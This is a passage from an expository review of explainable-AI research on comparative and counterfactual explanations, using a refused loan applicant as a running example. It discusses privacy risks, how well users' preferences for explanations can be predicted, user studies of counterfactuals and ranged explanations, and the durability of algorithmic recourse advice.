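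*Comparative Explanations for Recommendation* (Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues, 2024) leaves such comparisons out of its proposals because explaining why a system recommended something to another user and not to me would reveal something about that user's profile. The same problem arises in medicine when one patient's images are used to explain another's diagnosis. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires that the images be altered to protect the privacy of the patient they came from, while remaining intelligible and keeping the evidence that explains the diagnosis. These requirements can conflict, because the details that explain a diagnosis may also help to identify the patient.

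A typical case can expose one person even more, because the bank may show the same record to everyone it refuses. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) warns that using real records also risks membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was used to train the model. If the model was trained on patients with one disease, membership alone could reveal a diagnosis.

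One remedy is to make the record less precise. Under k-anonymity, the bank would release a profile only if at least $k$ people share it. It might tell Jane that it approved someone with an income of 35 to 45, a debt of 5 to 10 and one or two years in the job. But records in that range score anywhere from 18 to 41, so many people who fit the profile would not get a loan. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) measured this effect for generated cases. Requiring each profile to fit just two people usually protected sensitive information better, but it made many of the explanations invalid, and one kind of attack still often succeeded.

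The bank could instead average several customers. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes a method that groups similar records and shows one representative record for each group, along with a small decision tree. With Jane's simple formula, the average of several approved applicants would always pass. This isn't true of every model. Take the earlier variant that deducts another 10 points for a debt above 10 combined with less than two years in the job:

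| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 53 | 14 | 2 | 31 | Approved |
| Second customer | 45 | 8 | 1 | 32 | Approved |
| Average of the two | 49 | 11 | 1.5 | 21.5 | Refused |

Neither customer loses the 10 points, but an applicant with the average of their values would. If the bank presented that average as a typical approved applicant, it would be describing someone it would refuse.

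Inventing a person avoids this problem if the bank checks the invented record against its model. But invented records can reveal information about real people. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) shows that attackers can sometimes tell whose data trained a model from a set of counterfactuals, without access to the model. *Overlooked and Underutilized* calls for invented typical cases with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what the bank releases. The invented cases would also have to stay faithful to the real data, which gets harder as the limit gets stricter.

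If Jane suspects discrimination, she can't learn from an invented applicant how the bank has treated its actual customers. Somebody has to look at real files to find that out, and a regulator or court can do so without showing them to Jane.

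## Can an individual's preference be predicted?

Some people resent comparison with a stranger, and others find it helpful. If the bank knew in advance how Jane would feel, it could send her the explanation she would prefer. Ahn and colleagues want explanations to adapt to each user's traits and circumstances, but their own data offer little basis for predicting what a user will prefer. In the studies so far, age, personality and thinking style have predicted people's preferences weakly or not at all. Researchers have more accurately predicted which change a person would rather make to their own record, but only after watching that person make 25 similar choices.

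### What 77 people wrote about comparison

Participants in Ahn and colleagues' survey ranked the six explanations and then wrote down their reasons. Of the 698 participants, 77 mentioned comparison. The researchers grouped these 77 by what they liked or disliked and averaged each group's rankings.

| What they wrote | People | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike any comparison | 13 | Complete | Past self | Opposite outcome | Counterfactual | Case, thorough | Case, short |
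| Dislike comparison with others | 14 | Counterfactual | Past self | Opposite outcome | Complete | Case, thorough | Case, short |
| Dislike comparison with similar others | 14 | Complete | Opposite outcome | Counterfactual | Past self | Case, thorough | Case, short |
| Like comparison with typical or similar others | 17 | Case, thorough | Case, short | Complete | Counterfactual | Past self | Opposite outcome |
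| Like comparison with the opposite outcome | 6 | Opposite outcome | Counterfactual | Complete | Past self | Case, thorough | Case, short |
| Like comparison with their own past | 4 | Past self | Complete | Opposite outcome | Case, thorough | Counterfactual | Case, short |

The groups add up to 68, which leaves nine of the 77 people unaccounted for.

People wrote these comments to justify rankings they had just made, so the comments can't count as predictions. Those who liked a comparison unsurprisingly ranked it first. The lower ranks are more informative. The 13 people who disliked any comparison still ranked the past-self comparison second and the case-based explanations last, so they may have minded being compared with similar strangers more than being compared at all.

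The exact order of explanations means little in the smallest groups. If one of the four people who liked comparison with their past had moved an explanation from first place to last, its average rank would have changed by 1.25 places. Ahn and colleagues report only the order, so two neighbouring explanations could be nearly tied.

The groups are also self-selected. The survey asked people why they had ranked the explanations as they did, not what they thought of comparison, so many of the other 621 may have had views on it that they didn't mention. We therefore can't conclude from the counts of 17 and 14 that more people like comparison with similar others than dislike it.

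Each participant also read only one vignette, so someone who praised comparison with their own past may have been reading about the late arrival, where that comparison generally did well. Researchers would have to ask the same person about several decisions to find out whether a preference depends on the person or the vignette. But the comments show that opposite preferences exist, since 17 people gave their top two places to explanations that most of the other groups put last.

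### Tracing a preference back to a person's traits

Ahn and colleagues also looked for the sources of people's preferences with a path analysis, a set of linked regression equations. The researcher draws arrows from possible causes to possible effects, and the analysis estimates a coefficient for each arrow. A standardised coefficient of 0.10 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on the first variable are on average 0.10 standard deviations higher on the second, if the other variables in the equation stay the same.

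Their arrows run from age, gender and education to decision-making style, and from there to how motivated and able people felt to look into the decision and whether they saw an opportunity to do so. Further arrows lead to mental effort and finally to the person's opinion of the explanation. The vignette can influence most of these steps. Ahn and colleagues fitted a separate model for each explanation, to predict whether someone would rank it first or second on each of five measures. These are some of the coefficients they report:

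| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Being male | Rational style | 0.19 |
| Being younger | Avoidant style (puts off decisions) | 0.14 |
| Being younger | Dependent style (seeks advice) | 0.12 |
| More education | Intuitive style | −0.12 |
| Rational style | Seeing an opportunity to look into the decision | 0.12 |
| Avoidant style | Feeling able to look into it | −0.11 |
| Feeling able | Finding the counterfactual understandable | −0.09 |
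| Feeling able | Finding the counterfactual detailed enough | −0.07 |
| Feeling able | Finding the short case-based explanation useful | −0.10 |
| Unwelcome film recommendation | Preferring the past-self comparison | 0.12 |

Even the largest of these, 0.19, would explain less than 4% of the variation on its own. Indirect effects are even smaller because each is the product of several coefficients. Younger people tended to be more avoidant, avoidant people felt less able, and people who felt less able found the counterfactual more understandable. The effect of age through this chain is 0.14 × −0.11 × −0.09, or about 0.001, so knowing Jane's age would barely help the bank predict whether a counterfactual would suit her.

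According to the paper's text, people valued the counterfactual highly when they felt more able, but both coefficients for perceived ability are negative, which means these people rated it lower. If the coefficients are right, a bank that followed the text would send counterfactuals to the wrong people. For the short case-based explanation, the text matches the negative coefficient. The paper is also inconsistent about how participants rated the information's difficulty. It says in one place that a high rating means the information was manageable, but elsewhere treats a high rating as a sign of difficulty.

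Some of the small coefficients could also be due to chance. Six explanations with five measures each make 30 outcomes, so a trait with no influence would still reach the 0.05 level once or twice on average.

The strongest influence on people's opinions of an explanation was how much they thought it had improved their understanding. The bank can't use this to choose a letter, because Jane would have to read the explanations first. Asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding is also close to asking for their opinion of it a second time, and their answers had no significant link with any personal trait.

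### Thinking style and personality

In their 2021 conjoint studies, Ramon and colleagues gave every participant the cognitive reflection test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

People who scored higher more strongly preferred specific features to general categories in explanations of loan decisions. This held in both studies, for both approvals and refusals, but not for advertisements. Scores didn't predict whether people wanted three features or six. They predicted a dislike of counterfactuals only for approved laptop loans. The table applies the studies' choice formula to people with different scores.

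| Score on the test | Chooses specific over general features (mortgage refused) | Chooses counterfactual over one-sided list (laptop loan approved) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 64% | 42% |
| Average | 79% | 28% |
| One standard deviation above average | 89% | 17% |

Thinking style affects people's preferences here, but not enough to change which explanation the bank should choose. It should use specific features for people at all three levels, and send them all the list after a laptop loan. For refused loans, scores on the thinking-style test made almost no difference to how much people liked counterfactuals, so Jane's score wouldn't help the bank. These estimates may understate the influence of thinking style, because participants chose on behalf of fictional customers. But the test also partly measures skill with numbers, and some people on survey websites already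 know the questions.

Other researchers have studied the need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, with conflicting results. Cau and Spano describe two studies of music recommendations by Martijn Millecamp's team. In the 2019 study, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. In the 2020 study, need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived the explanations. Millecamp's team thought the results might differ because users had to open the explanations in the first study but always saw them in the second.

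Cau and Spano found no difference between people with high and low need for cognition in their own loan experiment either. The two groups were about equally accurate, reported similar mental effort, and gave most weight to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction and its stated confidence and accuracy. Each participant saw at most one kind of explanation, though, so the experiment couldn't show whether the two groups would have chosen different kinds.

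*Graphionale* (2026) tested whether people are better at judging a language model's answers when its reasoning appears as a graph instead of text. Graphs reduced over-trust more in people with a higher need for cognition, but also increased their under-trust more. Need for cognition did not reliably influence how the graphs changed people's ratings of the explanations. A trait can therefore affect how an explanation changes people's trust without affecting how they rate the explanation.

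Broader sets of traits have not been much better predictors. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check an AI system that flagged offensive comments and highlighted the words behind each decision. Age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits did not predict how much people used the system, and there was little sign that they predicted how well people felt they understood it. Older people and those more open to new ideas scored slightly lower on a test of actual understanding, but age and personality together explained only about 11% of the variation. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that lay users may be more alike than different, and questioned whether it is worth personalising explanations by such traits. They showed everyone the same type of explanation, so they didn't measure preferences between types. Winikoff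 did measure those preferences, and found few demographic differences and none by age.

### Learning what a change would cost someone

The bank could study Jane's choices instead of her personality. The smallest change that would get her the loan may not be the easiest for her. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tried to learn how hard each person found each kind of change.

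In a pilot study, 20 people imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and chose between two counterfactuals in each of 20 cases. One was nearer to the applicant's record, and the other was nearer after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose the one that was nearer without weights in 63.81% of cases. Plain nearness therefore predicted their choices better than the researchers' own guess about what people would find easy, although the result is often cited as a poor one for nearness and is not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Participants also disagreed with one another: one would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, while others thought borrowing less was the easiest change.

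The main study therefore gave each person their own weights. The personal cost of changing a record from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$\text{cost}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{Range}_i}$$

where $w_i$ is how hard the person finds it to change feature $i$. To estimate the weights, Choudhury and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a strength $\beta$ based on a person's choices between pairs:

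$$\Pr(\text{change } i \text{ rather than } j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is $-\beta_i$, so the features that someone is least willing to change get the largest weights.

Jane has three routes to approval, and the ranges are 100 for income, 40 for debt and 20 for years in the job. Earning 13 more has a length of 0.13, owing 6.5 less has 0.16, and staying in the job four and a third years longer has 0.22. With equal weights, the search recommends a higher income. If Jane finds a change in income three times as hard as a change in debt, and a change in job tenure twice as hard, the weighted lengths become 0.39, 0.16 and 0.43, and the search recommends paying off debt instead.

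Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between 25 pairs of counterfactuals, and the researchers used these choices to learn each person's weights. In the second, they saw 15 new cases, each with one counterfactual that was nearer on paper and one that had a lower personal cost, and chose the latter 80.2% of the time. This is the study's best evidence, because the weights came from earlier choices. With shared weights based on the pilot study, most participants had agreed with the recommendation only 40–60% of the time, which suggests that people's priorities differ.

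People also had limits on the changes they would accept. One said that a pay rise of more than 20% would require a new job, and another wouldn't try to raise a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Choudhury and colleagues built these limits into a two-stage model, which first discards any counterfactual that requires a bigger change than the person would accept, then picks the one whose changes would be easiest for that person. The model predicted people's choices with 84.37% accuracy.

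That figure comes from 27 correct predictions out of 32. If the choices were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues also tested the model on the study they had used to design it, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the result. The accuracy isn't directly comparable with the pilot's 63.81% because the people and the questions were different.

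Participants chose between counterfactuals, so the study can't show who would prefer a comparison with their own past and who would prefer one with another applicant. The method could probably be extended to those choices, but it would need enough of them from each person, and an applicant is unlikely to sit through a two-hour interview before the bank explains a refusal.

### Predicting, asking or answering questions

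A system that makes many decisions for the same person can learn which explanations that person prefers. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator. At each junction, an AI assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. Participants then said whether they would like that kind of explanation again. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

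The most successful version of the assistant used these answers but also took into account which kind of explanation helped the person avoid mistakes. People made fewer mistakes with it than with a version that followed their preferences alone or one that chose at random. They also felt it suited their preferences better than one that wasn't personalised.

Such feedback could help a navigation app learn whether its user likes comparisons with earlier trips. A bank might decide about Jane only once every few years, so it would have almost no feedback to learn from. Silva and colleagues also varied the form of the explanation, but not whom it compared the person with.

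Asking people what they want is simpler, and a little evidence suggests it works. Trapp and colleagues asked their 17 participants what sort of explanation they generally liked. Those who liked short explanations focused on solutions clearly preferred counterfactuals in the smart-home scenes, while those who liked longer ones focused on reasons strongly favoured causal explanations. The sample is tiny, but answers to this direct question distinguished participants' preferences better than answers to personality questions have in much larger studies.

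Choudhury and colleagues also recommend asking people about their limits instead of inferring them. If Jane told the bank that she couldn't raise her income by more than 20%, the bank would know not to suggest an income of 51, a rise of 34%.

But the answer may not hold for the next decision. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests how well AI assistants remember people's preferences about interaction, reviews earlier research on settings such as reply length. Most of these studies found that the best setting depended on what people were asking for, their circumstances or what they already knew. The test therefore allows the same person to have different settings at work and at home. Jane might want her bank to give a counterfactual and her doctor to give a comparison with her last blood test, so each would have to ask her separately.

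Wrongly guessing which kind of explanation a person prefers may do little harm if the explanation is otherwise good. Winikoff's participants often preferred one explanation when they saw both, but those who had seen only one kind gave similar quality ratings whichever kind it was, with no significant difference in any of the six scenarios.

The bank could also let Jane ask questions after she reads its letter, so that she wouldn't have to know in advance which kind of explanation she wanted. But questions alone are a poor substitute for the letter. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) tested people's understanding of a self-driving car's decisions. The median score was 56.74 with no explanation, 58.33 when people could only ask questions, and 65.07 with a ready-made explanation, whether or not they could also ask questions. People may need some information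 before they can think of a useful question.

Conversation can also make people trust a system too much. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, had 306 people judge loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some could look up explanations on a dashboard, while others got them through a conversation. Conversation improved understanding and trust a little, but both groups followed the AI too readily when it was wrong. This overreliance was worse when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that being able to explore the explanations made people think they understood the system better than they did. The participants played the lender, but an applicant with the same false confidence might accept a refusal that she should contest.

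The conversation offered five kinds of question: how a feature affects decisions in general, which features mattered most, what minimum change would reverse the result, what would happen with different details, and which steps led to the prediction. Jane could not use any of these to ask why her colleague got a loan or why the bank approved her two years ago. To offer her those comparisons, a bank would have to add them to the system, along with the records they need.

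Even a relevant answer may not correct an earlier misunderstanding. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), researchers interviewed people who had drawn conclusions that an explanation didn't support. Their first conversational system responded with more suitable explanations but didn't point out that the original conclusion was unfounded. Suppose Jane has read about the approved stranger and decided that she only needs to reduce her debt to his level of 6. If she asks what would get her a loan, the system could correctly answer that a debt of 5.5 would be enough. It would also need to tell her that 6 would not be enough, or she might think the new answer agrees with her earlier conclusion.

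## Does the preferred comparison help people understand and act?

Even if the bank correctly guesses which explanation Jane would prefer, a different one might help her more. In the experiments closest to her situation, about three-quarters of participants preferred counterfactuals to a ranked list of the most important factors. But a single counterfactual didn't help them get more of the refused applicants accepted, and it led to slower plans when it didn't fit the applicant's circumstances.

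### Four things a study can measure

Suppose Jane's letter tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 51. She may like the letter and feel that she now understands how the bank decides. Someone would have to test her to find out whether she does, for example by asking what the bank would do with an income of 45, a debt of 9 and one year in the job. It would approve the loan, because 45 − 18 + 3 = 30, but Jane can't work this out from the letter. The test also wouldn't show whether she gets a loan when she applies again.

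Different kinds of evidence are needed to show that people like an explanation, feel they understand it, understand it when tested, and act on it successfully. Preference rankings measure only whether people like it. Many inventors of explanation methods have measured none of the four. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 7% of papers proposing a way to generate counterfactuals test it on users.

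### Better and worse alternatives

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, used one experiment to measure how well people felt they understood, how well they understood when tested, and how well they performed. The experiment was an online game called Alien Zoo. Players started with 20 aliens and chose their food 12 times, picking up to six of each of five plants. After each choice, a model made the pack grow or shrink by up to ten aliens. Feeding the aliens more of one plant, up to five, helped the pack grow, but only if the player also included one or two of another.

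After every second choice, three groups of players saw counterfactuals. One group saw choices that would have given a better result, another saw choices that would have given a worse one, and the third saw both. A fourth group saw only a record of its past choices. Kuhl and colleagues analysed data from 158 players, about 40 in each group.

Players who saw only better alternatives ended up with the most aliens. They were ahead of the group without explanations from the fourth choice onwards, and ahead of every group by the eighth. Players who saw both better and worse alternatives came second. Seeing only worse alternatives was no more useful than seeing no explanation.

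Players could build a large pack by copying the better alternatives they were shown, without understanding the rule, so Kuhl and colleagues also asked them which plants mattered and which didn't. Players who had seen better alternatives averaged 6.6 correct answers out of 10, against 5.2 for those who had seen worse ones. The group without explanations averaged 6.7, but the analysis left out its many members who answered "I do not know", so this score probably reflects the most knowledgeable players.

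Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how clear and useful they found the information. Average ratings were 0.76 for people shown better alternatives, 0.71 for those shown worse ones, 0.75 for those shown both and 0.76 for those given no explanation. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), an interview about the study, Kuhl concluded that "objective performance and subjective feeling are not the same".

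Kuhl and colleagues suggest that better alternatives worked because they matched what players were trying to do. A refused applicant is also trying to improve a result, so the finding probably applies to Jane in this respect. It is less certain that worse alternatives would be useless to her. Players lose little when an imaginary alien starves, and a warning might have more effect on someone with something real to lose.

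### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual can also give a range for each feature. Jane's bank could tell her that it approves anyone with an income of 45 to 55, a debt of 6 to 9 and one or two years in the job. The weakest record in these ranges has an income of 45, a debt of 9 and one year in the job, and it scores exactly 30. The ranges give Jane many acceptable records instead of one, though they don't cover everyone who would pass. The approved stranger, for example, has an income of only 40.

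VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared counterfactuals that give ranges with counterfactuals that give single values. They asked 252 non-specialists to imagine that a lender had refused them, and showed each person one type of counterfactual as a table, a sentence or a diagram. Twelve questions tested whether people could tell which change would most likely lead to an approval, whether the lender would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application had the least room to change.

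| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Felt understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

People who saw ranges were also more satisfied and trusted the lender's system more. People answered the twelve questions faster with diagrams than with sentences (6 minutes against 8), but diagrams didn't improve their understanding.

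Felt understanding may be a better guide here than it was in the alien game, because people who felt they understood more also tended to score higher on the test. But ranges raised both felt understanding and test scores, and that alone would link them even if people were poor judges of their own understanding.

The test also suited explanations that gave ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues built the answer options by taking records that met the explanation and changing some of their values, and participants could see the explanation while they answered. People given ranges could often check whether each value fell inside them, while people given a single value had to guess how close was close enough. Of 125 people, 45 described guessing in something like this way.

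In a harder test, Röber and colleagues had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. Everyone saw the model's predictions for the first 20 houses. Some people saw nothing else, while others also saw either how important each feature was, a single-value counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges. The counterfactuals described what would have to change for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower.

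Only ranges significantly reduced people's errors compared with no explanation. The reduction was about 0.16 standard deviations, against 0.12 for single values (p = 0.079) and 0.10 for feature importance. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the explanation types, though they describe ranges as clearly superior. The effect of ranges just reached significance and was almost the same size as the effect of single values, which just missed it.

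Röber and colleagues also interpret the smaller errors as better understanding of the model. But participants could see the model's prediction, so they could have reduced their errors just by staying close to it. The next 20 houses provide a better test, because participants had to predict both the true price and the model's answer before seeing that answer or any explanation. None of the explanations made a significant difference to either prediction.

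When participants later chose between their own estimate and the model's, those who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. Choosing the model was usually sensible, because its estimates were generally better. The difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The experiment did not vary the model's quality, so it can't show whether ranges would also make people trust a bad model.

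The two studies are compatible if ranges help people interpret the case in front of them but don't help them much with other cases. That may be enough for Jane, because she can keep the letter and check her plans against it, and she doesn't need to predict what the bank will decide about anyone else.

### Contrasts that address a mistake

People can learn more from an explanation they find more complex. *Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024), an experiment with 762 people, compared explanations of why a system had produced a result with explanations of why it had not produced another. Participants found the "why not" explanations more complex but learned more facts from them. The "why" explanations are also described in the study as comparative, so the experiment doesn't necessarily show that a contrast is better than no comparison.

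The experiment also varied whether the wording referred to the system itself, as a person would by using "I". This made no difference to trust or understanding. The "self" here is the machine, so the finding is not evidence about whether people learn from comparisons with their own past.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues chose the contrast to match a mistake people were likely to make. Participants had to pick the best of seven kinds of exercise for an imaginary person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors in a group. A model trained on other laypeople's choices predicted that many would pick resistance training for her. The contrastive explanation was that Pilates would do more for her flexibility than resistance training.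 A one-sided explanation just listed everything in favour of Pilates.

Each participant chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people under one of five conditions, then for another five without help. The final five choices measured how much participants had learned. The scores below are adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

| Help with the middle 14 choices | Correct afterwards |
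|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a likely mistake than from the one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). It is less certain that matching the mistake was the reason, because the advantage over a random contrast wasn't significant (p = 0.09) and contrasts with people's actual choices didn't do significantly better than one-sided explanations. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the imaginary person in some way, which may have made the random contrasts fairly good.

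Among participants who had help from the AI, how competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. Those who received a contrast after making their own choice learned about as much as those who saw any of the other explanations but felt less competent, apparently because it is unpleasant to be told why you are wrong.

Learning more didn't help people reject the AI's wrong suggestions. They followed these 58% of the time, whether they saw the likely-mistake contrast or the one-sided explanation. Accuracy during the 14 assisted choices was also similar, at 56% and 58%.

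Jane's bank could try something similar. If many applicants assume that an extra thousand of income makes up for an extra thousand of debt, the letter could explain that it takes two thousand. But Buçinca and colleagues' participants were learning to make decisions, not reading about decisions made about them, and the contrasts they saw were between two exercises for the same person. The researchers also expect contrasts to be most valuable when there are many options, and a loan application has only two possible results.

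### Advice for a refused applicant

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on how to get a better result next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting a decision, which aims to change the decision already made. If the bank recorded Jane's income wrongly, she should contest the refusal rather than look for a better-paid job. Research on recourse usually assumes that the refusal stands and the applicant has to change.

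Hundreds of algorithms generate counterfactuals, many of them for recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested the assumption that counterfactuals are the best form of advice. Participants played career counsellors helping students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. The students were struggling to pay their rent, so participants had to get them accepted as early as possible, and they earned a larger bonus for successful plans that took less time.

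In the first experiment, each refusal came with either a counterfactual or a list. The counterfactual showed one set of star ratings that would have been good enough. The list ranked the three most important skills but didn't give a target. Half of the students could finish the counterfactual's courses in two semesters under their timetable. For the other half, those courses took three, although a different combination would have worked in two. The program that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable, just as Jane's bank has no information about whether she looks after a child.

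In two further experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the ranked list first with a bar chart and then with a pair of counterfactuals. The bar chart also showed how much more important one skill was than another. They analysed data from about 100 people in each experiment, all of whom used both formats. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the alternative first and the ranked list second.

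| Alternative to the ranked list | Students accepted | Semesters, timetable fits | Semesters, timetable conflicts | Prefer the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 | 74% |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual didn't significantly increase acceptances. It saved a little time when it fitted the timetable but added much more when it didn't. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means about nine in ten took three, compared with only about half with the ranked list.

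Most participants copied the counterfactual's courses, even when this meant a delay. With the list, they more often looked for substitutes. The employer's model gave 0.8 points for each star in the most important skill and 0.5 for each star in the second, so two courses in the second skill more than made up for missing one in the first. Participants didn't know these numbers, but they could see from the ranking which skills mattered most. The bar chart gave them more information and was more popular, but it led to plans that took slightly longer to complete when there was a timetable conflict. It may have drawn too much attention to the top skill.

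Two counterfactuals clearly raised the number of acceptances. They couldn't solve the timetable problem in the conflicting cases, because Upadhyay and colleagues had chosen two that both took three semesters. In other cases, only one of the two took three semesters, and most participants followed the quicker one. Their plans were faster than with the list (2.13 semesters against 2.34). Offering several routes can therefore work well if at least one suits the applicant.

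Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the delays, which makes sense for a student who might be evicted. Someone who would rather wait than risk another refusal might reasonably choose two counterfactuals over the list, so how useful an explanation is depends partly on what the applicant wants to avoid.

Participants stated their preferences without a timetable in front of them. Those who liked counterfactuals praised the exact numbers, and one who liked the list wrote that it "feels more like advice". People may choose the clearest instructions when nothing reminds them that these might not suit everyone. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where people generally regard counterfactuals as easier to act on than lists of important features, but counterfactuals that don't match their needs may be worse.

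These experiments used invented students and a simple model, and participants were planning for somebody else. They also don't show that every list of reasons would work. The ranked list showed what mattered to the employer in general, but the reasons in a real refusal letter may only describe what counted against one applicant. Upadhyay and colleagues also didn't test a complete explanation with all the numbers, which would let Jane check any plan against the bank's formula, because they assumed that institutions would refuse to reveal their rules.

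### Why a true counterfactual can be bad advice

Jane would have got the loan with an income of 51 and the same debt and time in her job, but it doesn't follow that she should try to earn 51. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats contrastive explanations and recommendations about what to do as separate problems.

One reason is that the change may be impossible for Jane. Upadhyay and colleagues imagine an applicant who can't work more shifts because of childcare, but who could use less of her credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. A counterfactual that mentions only income wouldn't show her this option. A programmer can exclude changes that are impossible for everyone, such as having owned a home for less time. But Jane has to provide her own limits, which is why Choudhury and colleagues recommend asking the person.

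The change may also have side effects. An income of 51 wouldn't be enough if Jane had to change employers to get it, because she would lose her year in the job. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* says that counterfactuals also often ignore the effect of income on savings.

Side effects can also help. If Jane stays in her job for another three years and gets pay rises that add 4 to her income, she will score 42 − 24 + 12 = 30, which reaches the threshold without coming close to 51.

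To give good advice, the bank would have to search through actions rather than records. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* describes this as a shift from the nearest counterfactual to "minimal interventions", the actions that achieve the result with the least effort. For Jane, the problem is

$$\min_a\; c(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\bigl(x(a)\bigr) \ge 30$$

where $a$ is an action or a set of actions, $c(a)$ is the effort it takes, $x(a)$ is her whole record after the action has had all its effects, and $f$ is the bank's formula. An ordinary counterfactual search skips the step from $a$ to $x(a)$ and changes the record directly. That step is difficult, because the bank would have to predict, for example, what a training course would do to Jane's income, debt and career.

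Even advice that is feasible and allows for side effects can stop working when the model changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) points out that it can also stop working when the other applicants change. The risk is greatest when people compete for a limited supply. Suppose a bank can afford 100 loans and sets its threshold at 30 because 100 applicants score at least that much. If 40 refused applicants then follow its advice and reach 30, 140 people qualify for 100 loans. The bank has to raise the threshold, and the applicants who followed its advice to reach 30 are the first to be refused.

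Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* describes a hypothetical university that screens applicants by the number of books their families own, assuming that book ownership goes with academic performance. An applicant could buy 1,000 books and get in without becoming a better student. If many did the same, the number of books would stop predicting performance, and a model trained on the new data would give it less weight. Later applicants who had bought books on the university's advice would have wasted their money.

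*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. It finds that recommendations may become invalid after the model is updated if they change features that don't cause the outcome the model is predicting, or if such features influence the recommended actions. It therefore advises recommending changes only to features that cause the outcome, and warns against standard counterfactuals, which don't make this distinction. For Jane, paying off debt is probably safer than staying in a job just to get the loan, because lower repayments make a loan easier to afford, while a long time in one job may only be a sign of a steady income.

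The bank could add a margin by telling Jane to aim for an income of 55 instead of 51, but she might then spend years working towards a higher income than she needs. It could also use past trends to predict where its threshold is heading. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* found that a simple method of this kind, which fits a model to historical data, gave advice that stayed valid for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* trains a program to give recommendations that should remain valid for a set period, allowing for how the advice itself will change the competition.

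### Comparisons that nobody has tested for performance

Nearly all the evidence on whether comparing people's records improves performance comes from comparisons with hypothetical records. There seem to be no tests of whether comparing people with their own past, or with a real person who got the opposite result, helps them predict a system's decisions or get a better result, although *Towards Realistic Models of Change* lists real profiles of successful applicants as one form of contrastive explanation.

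The evidence that typical cases help is hardly any stronger. QuickDraw users who saw typical drawings reported that they understood the network better, but nobody tested whether they did. There is some evidence that similar cases improve performance. In the Comparables studies, adjusted examples helped people estimate prices and salaries, but those participants weren't trying to reverse a decision about themselves.

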